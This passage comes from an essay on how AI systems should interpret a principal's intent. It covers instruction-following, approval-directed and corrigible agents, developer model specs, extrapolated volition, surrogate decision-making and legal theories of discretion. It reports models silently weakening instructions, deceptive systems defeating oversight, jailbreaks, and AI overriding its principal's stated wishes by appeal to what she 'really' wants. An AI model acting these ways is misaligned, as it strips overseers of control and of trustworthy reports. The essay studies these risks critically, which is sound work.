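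Other problems concern who counts as the principal. The system needs a way to recognise her that impostors can't fool, and a rule for what to do if she dies or if authority rests with a group whose members disagree. A government would have to settle all of these before relying on such a system. Outsiders can also "jailbreak" language models by wording prompts to get around the limits developers have set. Herd worried that training a model more heavily to follow instructions would make it more willing to follow an intruder's.

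Memory could change the system's aims more gradually. Developers train models to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems, and these aims sometimes conflict. Herd argues that a system that reasons about how to interpret its goals and remembers its conclusions is in effect changing its own alignment. If the president's AI once concluded that she cared little about roads and stored this in memory, that conclusion could affect every later budget, even if she had never said so.

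### Why Herd still prefers instructions to values

Despite these problems, Herd thinks instruction-following is a better target than value alignment for the first human-level AIs. A value-aligned AI that acted on its own would need the right values from the start, and nobody knows how to specify what people want from the far future. An AI that takes instructions lets people put off those questions and correct mistakes as they find them. Its principal could even get its help by ordering it to report honestly what it believes and how it might go wrong. That works only if the AI is already honest enough to follow the order, and Herd accepts that a thoroughly deceptive system would defeat the plan.

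Herd also expects developers to choose instruction-following. They already train models to follow instructions, and the people who run AI projects want to stay in charge of them. Customers who want help with their own work have little use for an assistant that pursues the good of humanity instead. Herd hopes that people will use instruction-following systems to work out value alignment later, though he has said that pausing development would probably be wiser than attempting either.

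His preference makes a great deal depend on the person giving the orders, who may be foolish or malicious. Some researchers who lean towards value alignment doubt that an obedient AI would make such people wiser. Someone who dislikes unwelcome advice can order the system to tell the truth and still get pleasing answers, which the system might even believe. This is especially so on questions such as whom to vote for, where nobody can quickly check the answer.

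A principal can also give up much of her control with a single instruction, by telling the system to do the right thing without asking her again. It would then behave much like a value-aligned AI, except that she could still withdraw the instruction.

### Approval and correction as goals

Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents has the agent predict its overseer's approval instead of asking for it. The agent estimates how highly the overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer never has to describe a final goal, so nobody has to write one that covers every case.

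Christiano hoped that such an agent would fail more gracefully than one with a fixed goal. A machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to stop people from correcting it, but an approval-directed agent doesn't, as long as it correctly predicts that its overseer would give resisting correction a low rating. Tricking her into approving wouldn't help either, because the agent is judged by the rating she would give the trick itself after careful thought. But an overseer may be unable to tell which of two complicated actions is better. Christiano proposed letting her use AI assistance to rate them, which makes the ratings better informed but also partly the work of machines.

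Herd's system reports its plan and waits for an answer, but Christiano's can predict the answer and proceed, so the president might never hear about the roads plan. Her AI would have predicted what she would think of the plan if she studied it, which is an idealised judgment on a question she has never considered.

Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, proposed in 2024 that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal. The system would regard itself as a possibly flawed tool and work to keep its principal able to find and fix its flaws. It would therefore mostly obey her, but it would also do some things nobody had ordered, such as warning her about a fault in its own reasoning. Harms argues that corrigibility is fragile when it competes with other goals, because almost any other goal gives a system some reason to resist changes that would interfere with it, whereas a system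 whose only goal is corrigibility has no other goal to protect. He also hopes that an approximately corrigible AI would help people make it more corrigible.

Herd thinks this would probably be a better target than his own if safety researchers could choose, since it avoids the conflict between finishing one task and accepting the next. He doubts that developers will adopt it, because they would have to change how they currently train models. It also offers no protection against a bad principal, who would have a powerful tool that helped her keep control of it.

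| Proposal | What the system infers | What the president still decides |
|---|---|---|
| DWIM | Which command she mistyped | The whole plan, since she has to write the program |
| Do what I mean and check | What she means by the order, and what each plan would do | Whether to approve the plan it reports |
| Approval-directed agent | How she would rate each action after long thought | Nothing at the time, unless it predicts that she would rate asking her most highly |
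| Corrigibility as the only goal | What she has asked for, and what she needs to know to correct the system | What it should do, and whether to change it or stop it |

### What developers tell their models to do

The companies that make the leading models have written their own rules for interpreting requests that combine parts of several proposals. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its GPT models to behave, and issued a new edition on 29 October 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company wrote that more capable models must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations that the instructions don't cover.

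Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of its approach. But the company writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries, developers who build products on the models give directions within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. A president using a product built on GPT would be a user, so her intent would count only within limits that OpenAI and the developer had set.

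In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which follows instructions only literally will fail in cases its users didn't foresee. But OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this substitutes the model's judgment for the person's. In its example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise that possibility and help the user think about it, but it should not treat its forecast of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. On this point OpenAI is closer to Herd than to Christiano, whose agent would act on such a forecast.

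According to Mowshowitz's summary, GPT should follow both the letter and the spirit of a request. If the request is ambiguous, it should cover all the likely meanings where it can. It should check with the person if it expects they might not endorse the request on reflection, or if there is a new opportunity they might want to take. Otherwise it should seek clarification as needed, or offer a safer alternative. Covering several meanings is easy when somebody asks for a paragraph, since the model can write two, but it would not help a president whose AI must choose which budget to take money from.

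OpenAI has recognised that the risk is greater when a model acts. In the 27 October 2025 edition of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It said the assistant should identify which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI said it expected agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects.

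For the president, the rule about side effects may matter more than the rules about meaning, since it should lead a model to mention the roads. The October 2026 edition moved that rule, "Control and communicate side effects", from the level that only OpenAI can change to the level that users can override. The president could now tell the system not to mention side effects. However, Mowshowitz reports an assessment by Claude Opus that the change makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Choosing between two plans that both fit the president's order is one such case.

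The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly says that Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, so giving only one would be too literal. Rewriting an essay's argument would be too liberal if someone asked for help with its flow, because they probably don't want the content changed. Claude should also consider the aims behind a request and the standards that the person takes for granted. A programmer who asks it to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out any other bugs it notices, but need not fix them. If the programmer wants a fix that Claude thinks is unwise, Claude can say so but should then do it the programmer's way. It should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and avoid assuming too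 much about what people "really" want.

The bug example is close to "do what I mean and check", since Claude infers an unstated aim and reports its findings but leaves the decision to the person. Whether it would do the same with the roads plan depends on its judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks that the October edition of the Spec probably increased the difference. A model that relies on character may cope better with cases that no rule covers, but its principal will find it harder to predict what it will decide for itself.

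In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz described the strategy of an earlier edition of the Spec as "do what I mean", and doubted that this would be enough for much more capable systems. He agreed that models have to follow the spirit of their rules to work well, but feared that a capable system under logical pressure would take that spirit much further than the rules' writers intended. He compared this to Isaac Asimov's fiction. In Asimov's later novels, robots conclude from their duty not to harm people that they have a higher duty to humanity as a whole, and they secretly steer its history.

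OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models clear, lawful work orders. Two Claude models from Anthropic altered or weakened the instructions without saying so in 36% of cases, compared with 6% for the other 13 models.

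## Stated intent and extrapolated intent

Stated intent is what the principal has said she wants, read in context. OpenAI's rule against privately deciding what a user really wants protects this kind of intent. Extrapolated intent is what she would want if she were better informed or had reflected for longer, and Christiano's approval-directed agent serves this kind. She can usually tell whether a system has understood what she said, but she is much less able to judge its claims about what she would want with more information or reflection.

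### Six targets for alignment

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI could align with, each meant to fix a flaw in the previous one.

The simplest alignment target is the person's instructions, where the agent does what it is told. Gabriel warns against this with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. The president can check whether the agent obeyed by comparing her words with the result, but an agent that merely recounted the waiting list would pass this check.

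An AI aligned with expressed intentions does what the person means. If the AI tells the president it thinks she wants shorter waits for real patients, she can say yes or no, and her answer very nearly settles the matter. Gabriel objects that intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful, and that a very fast system may not be able to wait for them. He also cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that intentions belong to larger plans that people leave partial and fill in later. The president's plan is partial in this way, because she has not yet formed intentions about roads or operations that she could confirm.

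A system could fill the gap from the president's revealed preferences, meaning what her behaviour shows she prefers. Suppose she has cut the roads budget three years running. She may care little about roads, or she may care a great deal and have had no money. Gabriel notes that many different sets of goals would explain the same behaviour, and that choosing between them takes contestable assumptions about how rational the person is. People also choose things that harm them, or want little because they have learned to expect little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment, since a click on a link need not reflect what someone values. The president can still dispute the system's inference, but she would have to argue against evidence from her own record.

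Informed preferences are what she would want if she were rational and had the facts. She can't confirm them directly, because she isn't yet that rational and informed. She can get closer by reading the files, but until she does, the system can attribute any "no" she gives to a lack of understanding. Gabriel points out that targeting informed preferences requires a corrective filter over the preferences people actually show. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) links the two targets to existing techniques: inferring goals from behaviour gives revealed preferences, and trying to remove cognitive biases from the inference might recover informed ones. The same three budgets could therefore support different plans, depending on what a designer counts as a bias.

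The next possible target is the person's interests, or what is objectively best for her. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about well-being than about what reason requires, since most accept that health, security and relationships are part of well-being. An AI with this target would treat the president's opinion of her own interests as evidence, much as a doctor treats a patient's account of her symptoms. The target also fits her order badly, because she gave the order to benefit the patients, not herself.

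Values are last on the list. Here the agent does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. If society defines it, the president is only one of millions of people with a say. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It proposes defining them as the criteria people use in choosing, except those that are only means to something else. A system could then ask the president which criteria she used in past decisions, and she could correct its answers.

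Gabriel prefers this last target, but he doesn't conclude that machines should ignore what people say. He thinks moral principles can leave room for a person's own direction within limits, as in John Stuart Mill's rule that people may act as they wish unless they harm others.

### Fred and the two boxes

The best-known account of extrapolated intent in AI is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In one example, Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for A but his volition is for B, since he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was.

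Suppose Fred asks for box A because he wants the diamond, which is actually in box B. A helper who knows this could tell Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. Fred gets the diamond in every case, but he chooses with knowledge of the facts only if the helper advises him or opens the boxes. If the helper moves the diamond, Fred never finds out that he was wrong.

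People make modest extrapolations like this in everyday life. A page on the AI forum LessWrong gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from a fridge that contains only lemonade. Most people would bring the lemonade, guessing that the friend would ask for it if he could see inside.

Yudkowsky goes much further. He asks what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Fred's boxes are an example of the first condition. Thinking faster would help someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would see a much simpler way after another week's thought. To illustrate the third condition, Yudkowsky imagines Fred deciding to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people, but he is really acting out of hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. If he hated less, as he hopes to,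 the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

He uses "distance" to describe how far such a process has strayed from the actual person. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the conclusion after an explanation. At a medium distance, they would need extended education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, their present self would find it incomprehensible. If the roads plan would close the route that ambulances use, the president needs only a sentence of explanation to reject it. Persuading her that her country should give up private cars would take longer.

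The extrapolation could also go several ways, which Yudkowsky calls "spread". For example, the president might choose the roads plan if she talked to surgeons first and the operations plan if she talked to bus drivers first. When there is too much spread or self-contradiction, Yudkowsky's young AI leaves the question open and calls a programmer, or shuts down. This is a sensible precaution, though the president may object that the AI consults a programmer instead of her.

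Yudkowsky's proposal concerned humanity as a whole. The first superintelligent AI would work out what people would want if they had also "grown up farther together", and act where their extrapolated wishes agreed. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could count for more than a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He first suggested that the AI should need much more agreement to steer towards a particular future than to steer away from one, so that people's distant future selves could easily warn them off something but not easily push them into it. Later in the essay he made these rules optional features of the starting design.

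Yudkowsky says that under such a scheme humanity would never hand its destiny to an external god, because the wishes would be humanity's own. But he doubts that people alive today should be able to veto the result, since an American from 1800 might have vetoed the year 2000 because of interracial marriage. He considers appointing a Last Judge, one broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it, but leaves open whether the scheme needs one. He also accepts that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and that the programmers' choice of a starting procedure could have enormous effects.

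Yudkowsky sets a much stricter limit for humans helping other humans. They should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict badly and are too fond of running each other's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should defer to him. Yudkowsky does not extend this rule to machines. He thinks that giving Fred a genie that explains why his wish is deadly, but grants it if he insists, is hardly better than shooting him.

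### Advice from an ideal self

Philosophers had been developing a similar idea for over a century to explain what is good for a person. The obvious version says that something is good for you if you would want it when fully informed. A LessWrong article co-written by crazy88 gives a counterexample. Someone who wants to see a film would benefit from looking up the times, but a fully informed version of them would already know the times and wouldn't want to look them up.

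Peter Railton's 1986 version avoids the problem by turning the informed self into an adviser. *Moral Realism*, which *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes, gives an actual person, A, complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited imagination and faultless reasoning about means, and calls the result A+. A's good is whatever A+ would want A to want if A+ were back in A's position. This change matters for an AI that models its principal, because an all-knowing president would need no briefing on the roads but might well advise the real president to ask for one.

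Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. According to crazy88's article, one of his objections is that there are too many voices. People's outlooks change, so the ideal version of the president this year may give different advice from the ideal version of her in ten years. Picking one looks arbitrary, and combining them requires a rule for weighing their views against each other.

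The adviser also has the difficult task of comparing lives. Sobel holds that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may make a person unable to judge another fairly. The adviser would have to live each life in turn, forgetting it before the next, and then recover all the memories at once. By then it might view those lives very differently than it did while living them, or it might have gone mad. An adviser used to perfection might also decide that the limited person it came from would be better off dead.

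Connie Rosati, who named ideal-adviser theories in 1995, questioned the adviser's authority because a fully informed self may have a mind so different from the actual person's that it's unclear why its wishes should bind her. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, repairs Railton's theory by restricting what the adviser may recommend. The adviser can reasonably want her to want something only if it could reliably convey its grounds to her and justify them publicly. For an AI, this comes close to requiring a checking step, since advice whose reasoning the president could never follow would not count as her good.

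Crazy88, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, instead proposes simulating many versions of the person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade as a parliament. This deals with the conflicting voices without requiring amnesia, although it is less clear that it stops the members from despising the person they came from. Crazy88 also points out that an AI needs only a good enough estimate of what someone values, whereas a philosophical definition has to hold in every case. That seems a fair defence of the parliament as a way to estimate values. The parliament does much less to keep the president in control, because somebody else would choose which versions of her got seats, and Crazy88 worries that mad versions might vote.

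### Berlin and the real self

The most famous political objection to all this predates AI alignment by decades. Isaiah Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, distinguished negative liberty, the area within which nobody interferes with a person, from positive liberty, which concerns who or what is in control of her. Wanting to be one's own master sounds harmless. Berlin's worry was about what happens when people divide the self in two, into a higher self that is rational and sees what is truly good, and a lower one that has impulses and makes mistakes. Once they identify the person with the higher self, anyone who claims to know what it wants can ignore what she says, force her to do the opposite, and tell her that she is free because this is what she really willed. (The vocabulary was not Berlin's own. London Review of Books' *A Third Concept of Liberty* traces his phrasing to Bernard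 Bosanquet, an earlier philosopher who had written of the "real" or "ideal" self.)

Berlin accepted that forcing people to do something for their own good is sometimes justified, but he objected to pretending that it isn't force. Elsewhere in the lecture, he says similarly that giving up liberty for equality or justice may be worthwhile, but the liberty is still lost. If an AI overrules the president because it knows better, she can complain that it has overruled her. She loses that complaint if the AI tells her that she has overruled herself, and it can then treat her protest as further evidence that she isn't thinking clearly.

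Berlin's argument applies only where the real person and the extrapolated one conflict. When the system chose the roads plan, the president had no view to override. The argument would apply if she later ordered the system to restore the roads money and it refused on the grounds that she would approve of the cuts if she understood them. Yudkowsky seems to have taken this objection seriously too. His 2004 essay said that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests, and in *What I Think, If Not Why* he described his most painful memories as the times when others thought they knew better and acted on his behalf.

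### Permission to correct

The best reply to Berlin is that people often want others to correct their mistakes, and can say so beforehand. Ulysses, for example, told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas until the ship had passed the Sirens, so they were following his orders when they refused to untie him.

The president could give her AI a similar standing order: if she gives an instruction based on a wrong figure, it should correct the figure and do what she would have asked for. Every such correction would then rest on something she actually said, and she could withdraw the permission, whereas those who act in the name of Berlin's "higher self" do so without the person's permission.

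How much control this leaves her depends on the wording of her instruction. Ulysses told his crew which plea to ignore and where the order would lapse, so they had almost nothing to interpret. "Correct my mistakes" is much vaguer, because the system has to decide which of her orders are mistakes and which are changes of mind. When she eventually overrules one of its corrections, it will have to decide whether that is a mistake too. Doctors and courts have faced this problem in practice.

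### What surrogates know

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out the orthodox order of priority for a surrogate deciding on behalf of a patient who can't. If the patient left an advance directive, a written instruction for this situation, the surrogate follows it. Without one, the surrogate uses substituted judgement, which means reconstructing what the patient would have chosen if able to choose. If nobody knows enough about the patient to do that, the surrogate does what would generally be best for her. The surrogate therefore relies first on stated intent, then on extrapolated intent, and then on the patient's interests.

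Substituted judgement began as a way of giving people's wishes more weight. According to Phillips and Wendler's *Clarifying substituted judgement*, English courts could once spend an incompetent person's property only for that person's benefit, even when the person would clearly have wanted to help needy relatives. Starting with *Ex parte Whitbread* in 1815, the courts began to consider what the owner would have wanted. American courts extended the standard to medicine in the 1970s.

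Surrogates' predictions of what patients would want are one of the few kinds of extrapolation that researchers have tested. Researchers describe a medical scenario to patients who can still decide, ask them what treatment they would want, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answer. Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies of this kind in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) and found that surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates did no better when the patient had picked them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. Phillips and Wendler add that when a scenario involves a large change in the patient's health, surrogates do only slightly better than chance.

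The surrogates were mostly spouses and children who had known the patient for years and had good reason to try to predict correctly. The studies compared their predictions with what patients said they would want in imaginary situations, which may differ from what the same patients would want in real ones. But surrogates did worst in unfamiliar circumstances, which is discouraging for extrapolation because a principal is least likely to have left instructions for those.

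Some critics reject substituted judgement even when it is accurate, because they think respecting people's autonomy means acting on decisions they made, not decisions they would have made. Phillips and Wendler reply that surrogates should rely on the kind of life the patient actually valued. They imagine a patient who always misjudged probabilities. Copying his likely mistake would do nothing for his autonomy, so the surrogate should apply his values to the correct probabilities. If another patient always refused injections and now needs intravenous antibiotics, it matters whether she refused because she valued a life without needles or for some other reason. This is the same kind of extrapolation as in Fred's case, constrained by the patient's own values.

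### A directive and a changed patient

In 2016 Marinou Arends, a Dutch geriatrician, ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe dementia. *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (Wijsbek and Nys, 2022) calls her Mrs Cornel. Her mother had spent twelve years in an institution with dementia. After her own diagnosis in 2012, Mrs Cornel wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband and was still "passably conscious". In 2015 she revised this to say she wanted it when she herself judged the time to be right. She also signed a standard clause accepting that a doctor might act on the request even if she had changed her mind by then.

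Eventually Mrs Cornel could no longer judge. She moved into a nursing home against her expressed will, where she was anxious, angry and often in tears. She told staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when Arends asked whether she should help Mrs Cornel to die, Mrs Cornel replied that this would be going too far. Arends asked three times, and Mrs Cornel never said yes.

Arends consulted two independent doctors, the family and the treatment team, who all agreed that Mrs Cornel was suffering unbearably and that her directive applied. On the day, Arends put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. Mrs Cornel half rose during the procedure and her son-in-law laid her back down. Arends took the movement for a reflex, and an anaesthetist later agreed.

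Five bodies ruled on the case, according to *Mutatis Mutandis on Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*. Prosecutors charged the doctor, Arends, with murder, and a district court acquitted her in 2019. The case then went to the Supreme Court to clarify the law. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2020) explain in *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor* that this procedure could have no further consequences for her.

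The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld the acquittal and held that a doctor may follow an earlier written request from a patient with advanced dementia, as long as the request specifically covers that situation and the doctor meets the law's other requirements, including that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The doctor must look beyond the request's wording to other circumstances that show what the patient intended. The doctor may not act if the patient's later words or behaviour show that her condition isn't the one the request describes. The Court also said that a doctor should consult two independent colleagues in such cases, and that a patient's unpredictable behaviour could be a reason to give her medication beforehand. DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020) reported that the guidance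 for doctors became less strict later that year.

So the Court started from a document the patient had written, and it told doctors to interpret that document rather than work out from scratch what she would have wanted. It treated her later behaviour mainly as evidence of whether the situation she had described had arisen.

Philosophers disagree about whether that gives the later person enough weight. Ronald Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, in having pleasant experiences, from critical interests, in living the kind of life one values. He thought that critical interests should take priority even when a patient has become perfectly content. Agnieszka Jaworska replies that many people with dementia still value things, such as their families, even when they can't work out how to act on those values. In her view, these people keep their authority. Wijsbek and Nys side with the Court,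 because Mrs Cornel no longer understood what euthanasia was and so could not have revoked her request. They still feel that killing a conscious person who doesn't know it is about to happen "smacks of murder". They also observe that her case was not the hardest kind. She was suffering, so her written wishes and her present welfare both favoured euthanasia.

None of this gives an AI grounds to override the president. The directive mattered because Mrs Cornel could no longer decide, and medical ethics requires doctors to defer to patients who can. A system that dismissed the president's objection as ignorance would be treating her as a patient who had lost that ability. There might be some support for this, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the capacity to decide as depending on how complicated the information is, and almost any national budget is too complicated for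 one person to understand. But even Dworkin thought that authority passes to someone else only after a much more general loss of capacity than being unable to make one complex decision.

### Machines that predict patients

Since surrogates guess so poorly, some bioethicists have proposed using software. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler described a patient preference predictor, which would use the preferences of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient wanted. Ten years later, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained further on the patient's own writing and other records of her choices, and argued that it was already technically feasible. Both were proposals, so they don't show how accurate such a system would be with real patients.

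The two designs would probably fail in different ways. The statistical predictor might be right about a patient for reasons unrelated to her, for instance because most women of her age refuse a certain treatment. The personalised one would at least draw on things she had said, but it could also give reasons she never had, fluently and in her style, and her family would find them very hard to dispute.

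Neither machine needs to be perfect to be worth using when the alternative is a relative who is right two times in three. The case for using one is far weaker when the person is awake and able to answer. The president's AI can ask her what she wants, even if it eventually predicts her wishes better than her husband could.

### Where interpretation stops

As a method of inference, extrapolation seems to differ from interpretation only in degree. Working out what someone meant already involves guessing what she would say if asked, and bringing a friend lemonade takes one more step of the same kind. Yudkowsky's distances range from the obvious to the incomprehensible with no natural break.

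Interpreting the president's order differs from serving her extrapolated intent in how the AI treats her disagreement. An AI that is interpreting her order has to change course if she says she meant something else, because its reading was wrong. An AI that is serving her extrapolated intent can treat her disagreement as one more fact about her and outweigh it with others. This is a difference in kind, however far the AI extrapolates. Even in Fred's case, a helper who forces box B on him after he has heard and rejected the argument is no longer carrying out his decision. Conversely, an AI could extrapolate very far, telling the president that after a year's study she would cut the roads budget in half, and still leave her as much in control as before, provided it waited for her answer.

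The president can decide in advance that some of her later objections shouldn't count, as Ulysses did when he told his crew to ignore his pleas to be untied. But she has to make that decision herself, and she has to be able to reverse it while she remains competent.

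## The objection that faithful interpretation is discretion

An AI that changes course whenever the president corrects it is interpreting her order, not overruling her. It may still take some control away from her, because working out what an order requires can involve choosing as well as understanding. This objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every instruction leaves some cases open.
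2. Evidence about what the person wants does not close them all.
3. Whoever settles an open case decides it.
4. Therefore, a faithful interpreter decides part of what happens.

The argument does not assume that the system is mistaken or dishonest, so it would also apply to a better-aligned system. Its conclusion is modest, though, because "part of what happens" could be trivial or enormous. "Decides" in premise 3 could mean only that the interpreter makes a choice, or that it makes the choice instead of the principal. The argument threatens the president's control only if the word has the second meaning, and several replies deny that it does.

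### Toy cars in the park

The best-known defence of premise 1 is *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961) by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. If a father takes off his hat in church and tells his son to copy him, the boy has to guess which details matter, such as which hand to use or where to put the hat. Telling him that every man must take off his hat in church leaves less to guess, but Hart argues that some doubt always remains. A rule against vehicles in the park clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles and roller skates, and somebody has to decide. Hart calls this feature of general language "open texture". Rules about how to interpret the rule can only partly remove the doubt, because they also consist of general words.

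*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an attempt to add such rules for AI. The researchers gave models prompts based on the principles that American courts use to interpret statutes, and built a process for rewriting ambiguous rules. Both methods showed early promise. If Hart is right, they can reduce the number of doubtful cases but not eliminate them.

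Hart traces the problem to two handicaps that affect anyone who makes rules for the future. Lawmakers don't know all the facts that will come up, and partly for that reason their aims are indeterminate. Suppose they ban vehicles from a park, and a child then brings an electric toy car. The lawmakers chose peace and quiet over cars and buses, but they didn't think about toy cars, so they never weighed quiet against children's games. Whoever settles the case has to weigh those interests for the first time, and doing so makes the rule's aim more definite.

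The president has both handicaps too. An AI with excellent foresight could make up for her ignorance of the facts, but it would not make her aim more definite.

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that AI developers now face Hart's problem, and that AI models resemble judges because they interpret language and choose between possible courses of action. Similarly, Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that when the principles developers give their models conflict, or fail to favour either of two answers, somebody has to add a judgment that the principles don't contain. Buyl and colleagues have proposed ways to measure how often this happens. Razeghi adds that even a model that asks a clarifying question, refuses or gives a tentative answer is applying its principles in one way when it could have applied them in another.

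Hart did not think that every application of a rule involves a choice. He complained that legal theorists tend to either ignore or exaggerate the uncertainty of rules. Most cases are plain. The recount of the waiting list, for example, clearly fails to carry out the president's order. Rules leave especially few cases open when they protect something that almost nothing outweighs, which is why a simple rule against killing works. The president could also give her AI a rule like this, such as "Don't cancel cancer operations", which would leave it little to interpret.

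Where no such rule is available, a legislature can tell an industry to charge a "fair rate" and let a regulator work out what that means, perhaps after an inquiry that hears both sides. The regulator then has discretion, but everyone knows it. Lawmakers could instead fix the meaning of every term in advance, but Hart objects that they would be settling questions "in the dark", before anyone knows what is at stake.

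Beccaria, in *Of Crimes and Punishments*, thought this drawback was worth accepting. He wanted criminal judges to apply the letter of the law, because a judge who consulted its spirit would be guided by his own passions, or even his digestion. A strict reading would sometimes cause trouble, but only until the legislature corrected the wording. But Beccaria's judges dealt with one defendant at a time, whereas an AI that followed the letter of the president's order could mismanage every hospital in the country before she could reword it.

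### Dworkin's sergeant

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's most famous critic, distinguished several meanings of "discretion" in *The Model of Rules* (1967). Suppose a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant has discretion in a weak sense, because he has to judge who they are. An umpire whose ruling nobody can review has discretion in another weak sense, even if the rules dictate what the ruling should be. But if the lieutenant tells the sergeant to take any five men he likes, the sergeant has discretion in a strong sense, because the order gives him no standard for choosing them. He can still choose badly, for instance out of spite, but any five men he picks will satisfy the order.

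Dworkin held that judges have discretion only in the weak senses. One of his examples was the 1889 case *Riggs v. Palmer*, in which a young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the old man's will. New York's statutes on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that people should not profit from their own wrongs. In Dworkin's view, that principle was part of the law and bound the judges just as a statute would. If principles always settle what the rules leave unsettled, then no case is open, however difficult, and premise 1 is false.

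The two men may have been closer than this suggests. The philosopher Roger Shiner defends Hart against the charge that judges in his theory have discretion in the strong sense, although he thinks Hart's language invited the charge. According to Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, Hart's 1956 essay on discretion described it as a reasoned and constrained kind of decision, somewhere between making an arbitrary choice and applying a definite rule.

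If Dworkin's view also held for instructions, the president's AI would never have to choose on her behalf. It would find the plan that best fitted her speeches, her party's manifesto and her past budgets. The view is harder to believe about a president than about a legal system, because courts have made many thousands of decisions and try to keep them consistent, whereas the president's record is short and she is free to contradict it.

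Dworkin also accepted that a record can support more than one answer. As Caputo notes, he discussed a case in which an English mother suffered severe shock after a road accident involving her family, and several plausible rulings were consistent with precedent. In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin has the judge choose between such rulings by asking which shows the law in its best moral light, and the judge's own convictions help to determine the answer. An AI that followed this method would choose between the roads and the operations partly by its own sense of justice. It would be acting like a value-aligned system on the question that the president had left open. Dworkin's reply therefore requires the system to look for the best reasons, but still leaves the choice to the system rather than the president.

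### Three explanations for one decision

A system might try to settle the open cases by studying its principal's behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system infers a person's reward function from what she does. This function assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much she values it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a system cannot infer this function from behaviour unless it already knows something about how rational the person is.

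Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function and a planner. Her reward function, *R*, represents what she wants and takes values between −1 and 1. Her planner, *p*, turns what she wants into what she does, and includes her reasoning, biases and mistakes. The result is her policy, π, which specifies what she does in every situation, so *p*(*R*) = π. They assume that the system knows π perfectly, so it can predict everything she will do and only has to work out why.

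Their theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* for which *p*(*R*) = π. To prove it, let *p* be a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Any behaviour therefore fits any set of wants, given a suitable account of how the person plans.

Suppose that in an earlier budget the president could cut either roads or operations, and she cut roads. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" explanations, which in this case would be:

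| How she plans | Value to her of cutting roads | Value to her of cutting operations | What she does | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
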